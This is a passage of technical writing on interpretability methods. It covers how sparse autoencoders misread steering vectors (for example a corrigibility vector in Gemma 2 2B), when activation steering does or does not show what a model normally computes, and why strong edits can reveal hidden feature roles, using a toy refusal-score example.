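Another way to find out what a steering vector contains is to run it through an SAE and list the active features. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, 2024) shows that the SAE is the reason this list often includes features with no obvious link to the behaviour. Their presence therefore doesn't mean that the vector isn't a sum of meaningful directions.

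One study used 340 pairs of prompts to build a steering vector in Gemma 2 2B for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction. It then passed this vector and a vector of zeros through a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The two strongest features were the same for both, with values of 95 and 36 for the steering vector and 89 and 36 for the zeros, so these values came almost entirely from the constants in the SAE's encoder.

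Those constants exist because ordinary activations have a default part that is present regardless of the text. For instance, activations on almost every prompt have a large negative projection onto the strongest feature's direction, and the encoder adds a large positive constant to cancel it. A steering vector made by subtracting one average activation from another lacks this default part, so the constant has nothing to cancel. Scaling the vector up to a normal length doesn't restore the default part.

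The SAE's feature activations also can't be negative. Of the features active on either kind of prompt, 51.2% were stronger on the prompts without corrigible answers. The steering vector should push these features down, but the SAE shows them as zero. It can also show a downward push on one feature as an upward push on another. Two features had a cosine similarity of −0.82, so a vector pointing away from the first had a strong positive projection on the second, which was rarely active on either kind of prompt.

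A strange SAE reading is therefore poor evidence that a steering vector is meaningless or nonlinear. Mayne and colleagues propose running the SAE on the original activations and then subtracting the feature values. This keeps the SAE's inputs normal and allows the differences to have negative values.

The later layers of a badly overshot model may have the same problem as the SAE. As the coefficient grows, their input looks more and more like the steering vector alone, without the default part they were trained with. Some of the nonsensical output may come from that missing part rather than from too much of the concept.

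### From steering to ordinary function

Interpretability researchers often use steering to find out what a feature does. If raising a feature makes the model lie, the feature seems to be involved in lying. This conclusion is reasonable when the edit resembles a change that ordinary text causes, but much weaker when the effect appears only at activations far outside the natural range.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, measured how large the difference can be. They used function vectors, which average the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task. They tested Llama on translating English to Spanish and Qwen on changing present-tense verbs to the past tense. Each test prompt had scrambled examples that no longer demonstrated the task. For reference, they replaced the last token's activation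 with the one from the correct prompt, at the chosen layer and every later one. The table gives the improvement from other edits as a share of the improvement from this replacement.

| Edit | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Activation from the correct prompt, at one layer only | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Steering vector, scaled to the natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Steering vector, at its tuned size | 54.4% | 82.4% |
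| Other directions, at the tuned size | 17.5% to 66.5% | −31.6% to 8.5% |

The tuned vectors were 77 times as long as the natural change in activations in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. At natural length, they had almost no effect. In Qwen, three other structured directions worked at least as well as the task's own vector, so even a large effect wasn't specific to that vector.

The experiment shows that a vector can strongly control a task without recreating the activation that the model normally has at that layer. The weak effect at natural size doesn't prove that the directions are wrong, since the model's own activation for the correct prompt also failed when inserted at only one layer. The information may be spread over several tokens and layers. The experiment covered only one task per model, chosen because steering worked well on it.

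In a contrasting example, the same researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to track a hidden yes-or-no value through a series of moves and write it down after each one. They then shifted the activation at a written value by the average difference between activations for the two possible values, without changing the visible text. The model applied the next move to the edited value in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for edits in random directions. Changing the next move changed the answer accordingly. This is good evidence that the model normally uses that part of the activation, because the edit had a natural size and its effects followed the rules of the task.

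A function vector produced the intended next value in 64% of cases in the first version, but its edit was more than twice as long, and at most 13% of the edit's energy (squared length) lay in the part of the activation that held the value. These differences might not be apparent from the output alone.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a direction found through steering as a "control handle". Claiming that the model itself uses that direction for a concept requires further evidence, such as effects that carry over to other kinds of text and combine sensibly with the rest of the computation.

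Researchers can also report how unusual their edited activations are. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compared its edits in Gemma 3 with the natural variation between 3,000 trials. The edited activations kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals and stayed within about 10% of their length. Edits made one token later disturbed the activations about as much but affected the model's stated confidence very differently, so general disruption is unlikely to explain the results. Length and angle are coarse measures, though, and can miss an abnormal combination of features.

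### Effects that only strong edits reveal

There is still a good case for strong edits. *Many Are My Names* (2026), which studies SAE features behind a model's Assistant character, argues that the obvious alternative, switching a feature off, misses too much. In a preliminary check, removing one feature rarely changed a behaviour already known to depend on it, because other features carried the same information. Steering adds to the signal instead of removing one of its several sources. The paper acknowledges that its steering takes activations off-distribution, and that its fixed strength, based on each feature's peak activation, is a convention chosen to give readable text.

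A feature's role can stay hidden when it is tested only within its natural range. Suppose that ten features each add 1 to a refusal score when active, and the model refuses at 5 or more. On a harmful request, all ten are active, so removing one lowers the score from 10 to 9 and the model still refuses. On a harmless request, none is active, and raising one to its maximum gives a score of only 1. The feature appears irrelevant until someone raises it to five times its maximum, which brings the score to 5 and makes the model refuse. Templeton and colleagues suspected something similar when they found that single features needed values beyond their observed range.

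A feature with no role in refusal could give the same result, so the strong edit can't distinguish it from a feature that has one. It might feed a unit that stays inactive at all of the feature's natural values and triggers a refusal only at five times the maximum, like unit 3 in the circuit by Grant and colleagues.

Smaller edits on well-chosen prompts can distinguish a real refusal feature from an unrelated one. On a borderline request where four of the other refusal features are active, raising the real one to its ordinary maximum takes the score from 4 to 5, and the model refuses. Raising the unrelated feature by a natural amount has no effect. Another option is to remove several features together. On the harmful request, switching off six of the ten lowers the score to 4, and the model stops refusing. A strong edit can still be a quick way to find candidate features for these tests.
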